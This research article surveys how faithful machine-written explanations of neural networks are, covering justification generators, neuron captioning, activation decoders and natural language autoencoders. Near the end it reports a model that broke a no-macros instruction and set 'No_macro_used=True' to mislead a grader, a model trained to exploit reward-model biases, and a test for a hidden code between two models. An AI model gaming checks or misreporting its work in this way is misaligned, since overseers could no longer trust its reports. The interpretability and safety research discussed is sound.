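Water fills much more of a photograph than an eye does, so the researcher should also cover an equally large area of sky for comparison. At least 18 photographs kept their label when either the eye or the water was covered, and for these she could cover both at once.

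Suppose she trains another classifier to rely on the eye, so that covering the eye changes 80 labels and covering the water changes 2. If the generator keeps writing the same sentence, the raters will again approve 95, even though the sentence was mostly right about the earlier classifier and is almost always wrong about this one.

### Early objections

Lipton (2016) raised this problem early, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He discussed a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, explained them. He warned that these explanations might not faithfully describe the agent's decisions, "however plausible they appear". He also worried that researchers who tuned explanations to please people could produce misleading ones, deliberately or not. He noted that people already give misleading explanations, as when admissions decisions credited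 to "leadership" or "originality" disguise racial or gender discrimination.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that people making high-stakes decisions should use models simple or constrained enough to understand directly, instead of adding a second model to explain the first. The second model can reproduce nearly all of the first model's outputs while using different features. For example, a model might use age and criminal history to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a second model could make much the same predictions from race, and its explanation could list race as the reason even though the original model never used race explicitly.

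Her criticism does not fit the Berkeley generators exactly, because they receive the label and do not have to predict it. But they have the same problem with correlated features, such as the grebe's red eye and the water around it.

Rudin also objected to demonstrations that show explanations only for the correct label. In her example, attention maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on one photograph of a dog. Someone who saw only the husky map might think it explained the label. The Berkeley group's small test with wrong species names was a useful check for this problem.

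Rudin also criticised DARPA's programme, whose call for proposals included a chart in which more accurate methods were harder to explain. She pointed out that the chart had no data behind it and no units on its axes. In her experience with structured data, such as criminal records, simple models were often about as accurate as complicated ones. She acknowledged that interpretability is much harder to define in computer vision, where deep networks have brought large gains, but argued that researchers could build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy.

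Jacovi and Goldberg were more cautious about this alternative. They argued that when someone claims a model is inherently interpretable, researchers have to test that claim like any other, and noted that many had once made the same claim about attention.

### Faithfulness in degrees

Rudin argued that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model. If an explanation model disagrees with the original 10% of the time, she wrote, users cannot trust the explanation model, so they cannot trust the original either.

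Jacovi and Goldberg agreed that explanations lose information, but they thought it unproductive to keep rejecting methods because of single counterexamples. They called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" that researchers will probably never find. They wanted measures of whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar inputs.

An explanation that is sometimes wrong can still be useful if users can tell when it is wrong. For example, "the classifier relies on the water" could be accurate for nearly all photographs of grebes on lakes and wrong for grebes on a beach. If the errors were scattered at random, Rudin's concern would be much harder to answer. Measuring faithfulness for groups of similar inputs would help show whether the errors are random or limited to certain kinds of input.

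The Berkeley explanations could score anywhere from very low to quite high on a graded measure of faithfulness, so using one would not necessarily show that they were faithful.

### Choosing human reasons that fit the model

In *Faithful Multimodal Explanation for Visual Question Answering*, Wu and Mooney (2018) described the Berkeley question-answering system's explanations as "post hoc justification" that did not truly reflect the system's processing. To improve on that system, they used the Berkeley group's VQA-X data but tried to train only on the human-written explanations that matched what their own model had relied on.

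Wu and Mooney's answering model divides an image into objects, such as a surfer and a wave, weights each object and picks an answer. The explanation generator starts from these weighted objects. To select the generator's training sentences, Wu and Mooney used Grad-CAM, which uses a network's gradients to estimate how much each object contributed to an output. They computed one list of contributions for the answer and another for the human explanation.

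The researchers kept an explanation if the surfer dominated both lists, and dropped it if the answer depended on the surfer but the explanation depended on the waves. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated, and used a threshold of 0.3. They also dropped explanations for questions that the model had answered wrongly. About 15,000 of 29,000 explanations remained. In one version, an additional training term pushed the two lists closer together.

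They then tested the sentences with LIME, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs. For each question, they made 256 variants of the input by blanking each object with a probability of 0.4. They ran the answering model on every variant and fitted a linear formula that predicted its output from which objects remained. The formula could use only a few objects, and the size of each object's coefficient estimated that object's influence on the answer.

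To compare these objects with the ones the sentence mentioned, they used the score

$$\frac{\sum_i |w_i| \max_{j \in \mathcal{L}} \cos(v_i, v_j)}{\sum_i |w_i|},$$

where $w_i$ is the LIME coefficient for object $i$, $v_i$ is its list of visual features, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of objects linked to words in the sentence. For each influential object, the formula finds the most similar object in the sentence and gives credit for the similarity.

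Suppose LIME gives the surfer a coefficient of 0.6 and the wave 0.2, and the cosine between their features is 0.3. A sentence linked only to the surfer scores

$$\frac{0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.3}{0.8} \approx 0.83.$$

A sentence linked only to the wave scores about 0.48.

The table shows results for three ways of training on 15,000 explanations. The LIME columns give scores when the formula could use up to two or three objects.

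| Training explanations | LIME score, two objects | LIME score, three objects | Grad-CAM similarity | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.601 | 0.574 | 0.38 | 83.4 |
| Filtered | 0.651 | 0.643 | 0.45 | 85.1 |
| Filtered, with the extra training term | 0.705 | 0.678 | 0.56 | 86.7 |

The rise in Grad-CAM similarity is unsurprising, since Wu and Mooney selected and trained the explanations to increase it. The LIME results are better evidence, because they come from removing objects and rerunning the answering model.

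A score of 0.7 is hard to judge, though, because a sentence about the less important object in the invented example still gets 0.48, and Wu and Mooney give no score for sentences linked to random objects. The test also covers only questions the model answered correctly. It checks the objects linked to a sentence rather than the sentence's claims, so "The man is riding a wave" and "the man is falling off" could be linked to the same objects and get the same score.

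Making the explanations more faithful did not make them less similar to human ones. With 15,000 explanations, CIDEr rose along with the faithfulness scores, although training on all 29,000 without a filter gave a slightly higher score of 88.8. But filtering cannot add reasons that people did not write, so if nobody gave water as a reason for calling a bird a grebe, the generator could not learn that reason through filtering.

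### A generator that never received the image

Ambsdorf tested whether measures like these can detect an unfaithful design. He used e-UG, a later system in which one network answers questions about images and the language model GPT-2 writes the explanations. GPT-2 normally receives the answering network's internal features, the question and the answer. Ambsdorf trained versions without some of these inputs.

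He expected the version without the internal features to be the least faithful, because its generator received only the question and answer, and the version with only the internal features to be the most faithful. The table gives results on VQA-X, and its two faithfulness measures apply to the words of the question.

| What the generator received | METEOR | Attribution similarity (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
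|---|---|---|---|
| Features, question and answer | 20.56 | 0.637 | 0.221 |
| Features only | 20.66 | 0.485 | 0.200 |
| Question and answer only | 21.63 | 0.599 | 0.129 |

Attribution similarity compares the words that contributed most to the answer with those that contributed most to the explanation. A score of 1 means the contributions match, and 0.5 means they are unrelated. To test sufficiency, Ambsdorf kept only the words that had most influenced the explanation and measured how far the answer's probability fell.

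The generator without the image had the best sufficiency score and the highest METEOR score of the three. The generator and the answering network both received the question, which may explain the sufficiency score. If the question is "What sport is this?", both networks probably respond to "sport", even if the explanation is unrelated to how the answering network used the image.

In a second dataset, e-SNLI-VE, the system decides whether a statement fits an image. Attribution similarity for words ranked the versions as Ambsdorf had expected. Sufficiency again favoured the generator without the image. Given a photograph of someone riding a horse and a statement about a person ordering an omelette at a diner, that generator wrote that a person "cannot be at a diner and at a restaurant at the same time". Its METEOR score was still almost the same as the full system's, at 19.15 against 19.24.

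The results for image regions were also discouraging. On e-SNLI-VE, attribution similarity averaged between 0.497 and 0.516 for every version with image features, about what unrelated contributions would give. Across individual examples, the correlations between the different kinds of faithfulness measure were all below 0.2. Ambsdorf trained each version only once, so small differences may be due to chance, but the measures clearly differed on which explanations were faithful.

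### Writing from the influential neurons

In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) argued that explanations generated from the label and image features, as in the Berkeley bird and driving systems, have limited faithfulness because the generator has no information about how the classifier makes its decisions. Their own system was trained without human explanations.

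Their system first estimates which ten neurons most influenced the label. A second tool describes the pattern each neuron responds to, based on the training images that activate it most. The system also records where in the picture each neuron was active. GPT-4 then turns these descriptions and locations into a paragraph. For a picture labelled "lakeside", the paragraph mentioned water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom.

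The researchers compared the paragraphs with image captions and with explanations from NLX-GPT, a system that answers questions about images. In one test, annotators covered either the parts of the picture that each explanation mentioned or everything else. In another, annotators read the explanation and chose up to five neurons from a list of descriptions, and the researchers switched those neurons off.

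| Share of labels that changed | Captions | NLX-GPT | Neuron-based text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the mentioned parts (higher is better) | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| Covering everything else (lower is better) | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| Switching off the chosen neurons (higher is better) | 20% | 19% | 66% |

These differences are large, and people also rated the neuron-based text more convincing, at 3.07 out of 5, compared with 2.25 for NLX-GPT and 2.08 for captions. But the neuron test favours the new system, because GPT-4 wrote its text from the same kind of descriptions that the annotators chose from. The new system's texts are also longer, so annotators may have covered more of the picture.

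In the second row, where only the mentioned parts remained visible, the label changed for two-thirds of the pictures. The white rectangles could have caused some of these changes, but the classifier probably also used evidence that the text left out. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not completely faithful, because both the choice of neurons and the descriptions can be wrong. The conversion to text also adds errors. Reviewers found unsupported information in 8% of the texts and omissions in 44%.

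### When a checkable reason is enough

The Berkeley researchers never promised in their bird papers to explain how the model worked, and it would be unfair to treat those systems as failed attempts to do so. Their approach gets some support from Lipton, who argues that an explanation can be informative without showing how a model works, as when a diagnostic model points a doctor to similar cases. Human explanations may be like this too, since people may use different processes to make decisions and to explain them.

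Someone using an app to identify a bird mainly wants to know whether the name is right. The explanation "because it has a red eye" helps even if the classifier relied on the water in the photo, because the user can check the eye, and a red eye is independent evidence for the name. The explanation doesn't help predict how the classifier would label a grebe standing on sand, but most users will never need to predict that.

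A refused loan is different. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss the notices that US lenders must send to people they turn down. By law, these notices must give the principal reasons on which the decision was actually based. Suppose a lender gives high debt as the reason, but its model relied on the applicant's short credit history. The applicant does have high debt, and many people would accept that as a sensible reason, but she might spend a year paying it off and still not get the loan.

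Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's utility, meaning whether it helps people achieve their goals, from its faithfulness and plausibility. The best defence of the Berkeley justifications is their utility, which the group tested to some extent, for example by asking people to use a sentence to pick out the right bird. These tests can support using the justifications in a bird app, but not in a loan notice or a report on why a car crashed.

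### Measures that still disagree

Many methods now exist for measuring the faithfulness of the Berkeley systems' explanations, but the result could depend on the method chosen. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their analysis covers explanations that highlight or score parts of the input, not free text.

A hypothetical example makes two of the three measures easy to compare. A classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of being a heron. One explanation highlights the water, and the other highlights the bill.

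| Explanation | Probability with only this part visible | Probability with this part removed |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Bill | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Sufficiency measures how much the probability falls when only the highlighted part remains. It falls by 0.30 for the water and 0.60 for the bill, so the water is the better explanation on this measure. Comprehensiveness measures how much the probability falls when the highlighted part is removed. It falls by 0.10 for the water and 0.25 for the bill, so the bill is better on this measure.

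Both measurements are correct, but they address different questions, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't determine which question to ask. The choice must depend on what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. When the explanation is a sentence, even what it claims is uncertain. "Because it has a red eye" could mean that the classifier would have given another name without the eye, that the eye alone was enough, or only that the eye raised the score.

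Researchers studying language models have recently had similar trouble. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know whether this text reports what led to the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) gave 12 models questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor had suggested it. He then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where the model had switched to the hinted answer.

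He did this in three ways. The first searched the text for set phrases, and the second added a panel of language models for cases the search missed. The third asked another model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The table shows the percentage of cases each method counted as faithful.

| Method | All cases | Hints that invite the model to agree with someone | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
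|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase search | 74.4% | 96.8% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Phrase search and panel | 82.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 53.9% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

The ranking of the 12 models changed too. Qwen3.5-27B fell from first with the panel to seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

Young takes this as evidence that faithfulness is not an objective, measurable property of a model. The results better support the narrower conclusion that the two methods measure different things. A model can mention a professor's suggestion without presenting it as a reason, so searching for mentions and judging reasons should give different numbers. For another type of hint, the numbers differed by only 2.9 points, so the choice of method does not always matter this much.

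Faithfulness measures can also disagree on individual explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two measures gave opposite results on 48% of the cases in ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four language models, which is close to the 50% expected from two coin flips.

Still, different measures of faithfulness seem to have something in common, even if they often disagree about a single explanation. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) compares measures based on the text a model works from with measures based on its internal parameters. Training a model to do better on the first kind also improved its score on the second in 40 of 48 cases, though the size of the improvement varied widely.

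Researchers could test the measures themselves on models whose relative faithfulness is already known. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) does this and finds that one of its proposed measures is unreliable on its own. A similar check of the Berkeley generators could use models built to reach the same outputs for different, known reasons.

### Swapping in a classifier that uses different cues

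For the bird system, the test would need two classifiers that give each bird the same name but rely on different parts of the picture. Researchers would have to train two whole networks, because replacing only the final layer would leave the generator's inputs unchanged.

Researchers could cut birds of about 20 species out of their photographs and paste them onto new backgrounds. They would train one classifier on blurred birds, with a different background for each species, so that it had to learn the backgrounds. They would train a second on sharp birds with random backgrounds, so that it had to learn the birds. The test pictures would show sharp birds on the backgrounds that matched their species, and the researchers would keep only the pictures that both classifiers labeled correctly.

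Next, they would swap the backgrounds to check that the first classifier's labels followed the background and the second's followed the bird. They would then train a generator of the 2016 design for each classifier, using the same human sentences, and compare what the two generators wrote about each test picture. A reader could read both sentences and guess which came from the classifier that relied on backgrounds. Random guesses would be right half the time. With 400 pictures, the standard error would be 2.5 percentage points, so guessing right 60% of the time would be clear evidence of a difference.

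A difference between the two classifiers' sentences would not be enough to show faithfulness. The first classifier's features might contain little information about the bird, which could make its generator's sentences vague or wrong enough for readers to notice. To be faithful, those sentences would have to mention the background, and they probably would not, since the human sentences mostly describe birds. The researchers should also retrain the second classifier from a different random start to find out how much the sentences vary when the cues stay the same.

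The two bird classifiers agree only on the selected pictures. Their labels differ once the backgrounds change, so a faithful method should explain them differently. This test is consistent with an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in earlier research, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models whose predictions always match.

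The driving system would allow an even more informative test. Researchers could train one controller on video with the traffic lights painted out and another on video with the vehicles ahead painted out. They could then choose clips in which a car stops behind others at a red light and both controllers predict braking. A faithful generator should cite the stopped car for the first controller and the red light for the second. If the aligned generators did this more often than the unaligned one, that would be direct evidence that alignment makes the sentences more faithful. If the unaligned generator did it just as often, the information must have come from the controller's features or predictions rather than its attention map.

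## From justifying decisions to describing the inside of a model

At the end of their 2016 bird paper, Hendricks and colleagues predicted that later models would look deeper into networks and "perhaps begin to explain the internal mechanism of deep models". Researchers have since built several kinds of system that describe the inside of a network in words. Most of these describe a single neuron, or the list of numbers that a language model computes for one word, rather than explaining a decision.

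A description of a neuron is easier to check than a justification of a decision, because researchers with access to the network can record when the neuron is active and compare the record with the description.

### Bird explanations from internal activations

The first attempt, *InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017), also used a bird classifier and gave its internal activations to an explanation generator. Barratt did the work at Berkeley, although the paper lists him at Stanford.

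Barratt trained a small network to turn the same 8,192 image features used in the 2016 system into probabilities for the 200 species. Some versions of the network had one, two or three hidden layers. The generator received the activations of all the layers, joined into one list. These included the probabilities of the runner-up species and the intermediate results, while the 2016 generator received only the image features and the name of the predicted species.

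| What the generator received | METEOR | CIDEr | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features only | 32.2 | 55.5 | 81.3% |
| Species probabilities only | 35.0 | 68.3 | 81.3% |
| Activations, one hidden layer | 36.1 | 73.5 | 81.5% |
| Activations, two hidden layers | 37.9 | 82.1 | 79.0% |
| Activations, three hidden layers | 31.7 | 54.3 | 76.7% |
| 2016 full model, for comparison | 29.2 | 56.7 | – |

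Much of the rise in METEOR from 29.2 to 37.9 is unrelated to hidden layers. Barratt's version that used only image features scored 32.2, whereas the 2016 description model scored 27.7 with the same kind of input, so something else in his setup added about 4.5 points. He may have scored each sentence against more human descriptions, since he writes that the dataset has ten per image, whereas the 2016 paper used five.

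The version with only the species probabilities scored 35.0, much as the 2016 definition model had done well with only the species name. Barratt suggests that this version probably memorised the best explanation for each species. Two hidden layers added another 2.9 points, but three brought the score below that of the image features alone.

Barratt took the results as substantial evidence that a network's activations contain a representation of its reasoning. They show only that the activations help predict what a person would write about the bird. A hidden layer trained to separate similar species should help with that, because the species largely determines the wording. He could have switched off a hidden unit that raised the probability of "tree sparrow" and checked whether the sentence changed along with the classification, but the paper reports no such test.

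### Captions for single neurons

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), from MIT and two other institutions, introduced MILAN, a method that captions each neuron in an image network. The paper cites the 2016 bird system, the phrase-critic and the question-answering system as work that explains individual decisions, and argues that such explanations do not help people interpret a model as a whole.

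MILAN first collects the 15 images that activate a neuron most and marks the regions where the neuron was active, called its exemplars. One neuron in a scene-classification network responded to patches of grass near animals but not to grass alone. No single image could show this, so the caption has to describe what the regions have in common.

To get training data, the researchers showed such sets of regions to Mechanical Turk workers and asked what the regions had in common. They collected three descriptions for each of about 20,000 neurons in seven networks. Unlike the people who described birds for the 2016 system, these workers saw something the network had produced, so their descriptions could reflect unusual patterns in what a neuron responded to.

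The researchers then tested MILAN on networks left out of its training. They compared its captions with human ones using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning based on a language model. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, while an earlier method that picks one label from a fixed list scored between 0.21 and 0.25.

MILAN makes familiar mistakes. It described one neuron as responding to "noodle dishes", although the human description listed animals, food, instruments and objects in yellow and green. It described another as responding to athletes, which is a sensible guess about a sports photograph but wrong about the neuron, because the highlighted regions showed the crowd. *CoSy* (2024), which evaluates methods of this kind, adds that MILAN needs a labelled dataset, which limits its use on tasks that the dataset does not cover.

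### The same preference for specific text

The 2016 bird reward and MILAN's score favour specific wording for the same mathematical reason. The bird reward was the probability of the species $C$ given the sentence $w$. By Bayes' rule, its logarithm is

$$\log p(C \mid w) = \log p(w \mid C) - \log p(w) + \log p(C).$$

The last term does not depend on the sentence, so for a given species the reward is highest when the sentence is much more likely for that species than for birds in general.

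MILAN chooses the description $d$ of a neuron with exemplars $E$ that maximises

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d).$$

A captioning model provides the first term and a language model provides the second, both trained on the workers' descriptions. With $\lambda = 1$, the expression is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the exemplars, which has the same form as the bird reward. It also equals $\log p(E \mid d) - \log p(E)$, so the best description makes the exemplars most probable.

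Suppose 20% of descriptions of bronzed cowbirds mention a "pointy beak", compared with 5% of all bird descriptions. For "red eye", the figures are 5% and 0.1%. The table gives the score for each phrase, calculated using natural logarithms with the cowbird as the target.

| Phrase | Probability for this species | Probability for any bird | Score with $\lambda = 1$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
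| Pointy beak | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1.39 | −1.01 |
| Red eye | 0.05 | 0.001 | 3.91 | −1.61 |

With $\lambda = 1$, "red eye" is preferred to "pointy beak" by a wide margin. If all 200 species are equally common, a classifier given only "red eye" would assign the cowbird a probability of 0.25, compared with 0.02 if given only "pointy beak".

MILAN uses $\lambda = 0.2$, which gives a mild preference for specific text, because the full score penalises common words such as "the" and produces clumsy text. At that setting, "pointy beak" scores highest in this example. Compared with ordinary captioning of the exemplars, MILAN's score improved BERTScore by 0.08 on one network and by only 0.01 on another. The bird system made a similar compromise by combining its reward with a loss that favoured human-sounding sentences.

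The two methods get their targets from different sources, the species from the dataset and the exemplars from the network. If researchers retrained a neuron to respond to water instead of red eyes, its exemplars would change, and a description that mentioned red eyes would no longer score highly.

### Predicting a neuron's activity from its description

In 2023, OpenAI researchers extended neuron descriptions to language models, using one language model to describe the neurons of another. They had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activation at each word and write a short description of what the neuron responded to. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and a passage and had it predict the activation at each word, a step called simulation. A description scores well if the predicted activations rise and fall with the real ones.

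The 2016 sentence classifier worked on a similar principle to the simulator, but it used the text to predict the bird's true species rather than a neuron's activity.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "grebe", "lake", "boat" and "tax" are 9, 8, 7 and 0. Someone who noticed that it was most active on "grebe" might describe it as responding to water birds.

| Description | grebe | lake | boat | tax | Correlation with the real activations |
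|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 9 | 8 | 7 | 0 | – |
| "Names of water birds" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| "Things found on water or near it" | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0.98 |

Both descriptions are fluent and fit the strongest activation. The simulation, a kind of check the bird system lacked, separates them because it also covers words that the first description gets wrong.

A high correlation doesn't show that the neuron affects the model's output. Later layers may not use it, in which case even an accurate description of the neuron doesn't explain why the model produced that output.

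### Putting questions to activations

A language model computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for each word at each of its layers. An activation can contain information about the topic, the speaker, earlier instructions and what the model may write next. Describing it neuron by neuron would take thousands of captions.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that read a whole activation at once. Patchscopes (2024) copies an activation into a different prompt and lets the model continue the text. For example, if the model has just processed "United Kingdom", researchers can insert that activation into a prompt about a country's largest city and see whether the model writes "London". Patchscopes needs no training, but because the model was not trained to interpret activations inserted this way, the output can distort or omit what the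 activation contained.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a model to answer questions about another model's activations. They compare their method to the way vision-language models learn from questions and answers about images, with an activation in place of the image. They also worked at Berkeley, though none of them had written the bird, question-answering or driving papers.

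Each training example starts with an instruction whose effect is known, such as telling a model to "evoke a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The researchers save an activation from the model as it reads this instruction. They pair it with a question about how the assistant writes its responses and an answer that mentions self-assured victory. A second model, the decoder, learns to give that answer from the activation and the question.

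An existing language model wrote the instructions, questions and answers used to train the LatentQA decoder. Like the people who wrote reasons for the Berkeley systems, it had no access to the activations. The decoder does receive an activation, but not the original instruction. It therefore has to get its answer from the activation, unless the question gives the answer away, whereas a bird generator could write a reasonable sentence from the species name alone.

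That is an improvement, but the decoder can still use the activation to identify what text the model was processing, then output whatever is usually true of such text. If it identified the subject as a western grebe, it could output "red eyes" whether or not the model had represented the eyes. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found this kind of failure to be severe and common in existing systems.

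Later projects trained decoders more broadly. Earlier decoders had been trained and tested on narrow tasks, so *Activation Oracles* (2025) used more varied training data and tested decoders on tasks very different from those in training. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trained one decoder to describe activations from several model families, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, whereas most earlier decoders could read only the model they came from.

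### Rebuilding an activation from its description

All these decoders learn from answers that someone already knows. This excludes the most interesting cases, in which a model represents something that researchers have not thought of. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by scoring each description on how well another model could rebuild the activation from it.

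Their system, developed at Anthropic, has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. The verbalizer's reward is

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, as the bird generator did. If one treats the reconstruction errors as normally distributed, this reward is also a log-probability of the activation given the text, up to scale and a constant. The Bayes identity then applies again, and the reward favours text specific to one activation.

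The table compares these systems.

| System | What the text describes | Where the first training text came from | What a second model recovers from the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 bird generator | A bird | People who saw the photograph | The true species |
| MILAN | A neuron in an image network | People who saw the neuron's exemplars | Nothing directly; the score favours text that makes the exemplars probable |
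| OpenAI, 2023 | A neuron in a language model | None specific to the task | The neuron's activation at each word |
| LatentQA | An activation | A language model that wrote the instructions and answers | Nothing; training compares the text with a known answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | An activation | Summaries by Claude of the text being read | The activation |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction as the share of variation between activations that the system reproduces. A system that always gave the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. As training progressed, the descriptions also did better on five tests where the researchers knew something the activation should contain, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy with Claude Opus 4.6 rose only from 83%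 to 86%.

The reward does not require readable text. Unlike the bird system's sentence classifier, which was fixed, the reconstructor trains together with the verbalizer, so the two could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction quality fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

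### Fluent descriptions that fit expectations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained the verbalizer on Claude's summaries of the text the model had been reading, to keep the verbalizer's output readable. Without this step, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. But this training also means that the verbalizer starts by writing what a reader of the input text would expect.

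*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 forum post, tests how much the starting point matters. Some autoencoders were first trained to give plausible descriptions and others to give implausible ones, such as a claim that a baking recipe was about dogs. Training for reconstruction then lowered plausibility from 21% to 7.6% in the first group and raised it from 0.08% to 0.7% in the second. The post concludes that these results, if they hold at larger scale, cast doubt on the method's usefulness. It uses "plausible" instead of "true" because an odd description might still be right about the computation.

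A description can become more informative in some respects while reading less plausibly, so these results do not directly contradict the improvement that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured. But the results make it hard to attribute the descriptions' sensible tone to the reconstruction reward, and that tone may come mostly from the summaries.

The descriptions also often made false claims about the text, at a rate that stayed roughly flat throughout training. For a text about historical records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, for example, the verbalizer named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and so were claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words.

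The reward partly explains why the false details survive. The chronicle's name is wrong, but the reconstructor can still infer from it that the text is about Korean history. The bird reward had the same weakness. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated false ones. These trends were noisy, and the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

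*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tests each claim in a description by reversing it and measuring how much the reconstruction worsens. The reconstruction sometimes depends on the wording of a false claim, so the paper judges separately whether each claim is true of the activation and whether the reconstruction depends on it. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) likewise scores usefulness, invented content and writing quality separately, instead of relying on reconstruction.

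Claims about what a model is "thinking" are harder to check than claims about the text it is reading. In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a task, but used one anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used=True". According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader. This may be correct, but a person who read only the script would suspect the same thing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their five tests have a similar limit, because a language model with access to the full text would probably score highly on them.

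The best evidence comes from descriptions that include something a reader would not have guessed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the answer began, and in one transcript they mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

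A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit 47 supposed biases in the models that score its answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. The model had learned about these biases from invented documents describing an Oxford study. Using the autoencoder, an automated investigator could identify the cause of the behaviour even without seeing the training data. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a large set of reusable components, did not reliably help.

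The autoencoder's training data did not include the invented documents, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model and so had implicit knowledge of them. When a description mentioned the Oxford study, the mention could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's memory. Feeding this verbalizer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help separate these sources, because any mention of the study would then have to come from memory.

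Asking a decoder direct questions can worsen its tendency to make things up. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering decoders, rewording a question could raise or lower the scores by up to 10%. One decoder, asked about a case in which a model had avoided helping someone bypass an electronic lock, confidently made up a reason about memorable brand names. The researchers used a simple training recipe and one narrow dataset, so better decoders may do this less often.

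### Information that a network contains but does not use

An accurate description of an activation may have nothing to do with the model's output. Suppose a bird classifier's activation has two numbers, 3 for water and 4 for a long neck. If the classifier's "western grebe" score gives water a weight of 0 and the neck a weight of 1, the score is 4. A decoder could correctly report water even though it did not affect the score.

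Researchers can test for influence by removing the information. If $w$ is the direction in which the activation $h$ encodes water, they subtract the part of $h$ that lies along it:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

In the example, $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$ and the score stays at 4. If the weights had been 1 and 0, the score would have dropped from 3 to 0. Barez and colleagues call this amnesic probing. They caution that an unchanged output does not prove that the network does not use the removed information, because the network may also store it elsewhere. Masking one lane marking at a time in a driving video has the same limitation.

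The MILAN paper reports several tests of how neurons influence a model's decisions. One used a classifier trained on ten kinds of object, with the correct label printed in the corner of half the training images. On 1,000 test images with random labels in the corner, the classifier was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.9% without misleading labels. MILAN's captions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Deleting 13 of these 300 neurons raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, or about 49 images.

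The researchers had used the misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete, which inflates the result. When they set the number without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. When they chose neurons in the same way but ignored the captions, the gain was less than one point, so the captions identified neurons that contributed to the mistakes. The test does not show that all 300 captions were correct.

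The researchers also deleted neurons from another network, and accuracy fell faster when they started with neurons whose captions had many adjectives than when they deleted neurons at random. These neurons may matter more because of what they detect, but they are also most common in early layers, where damage affects every later layer.

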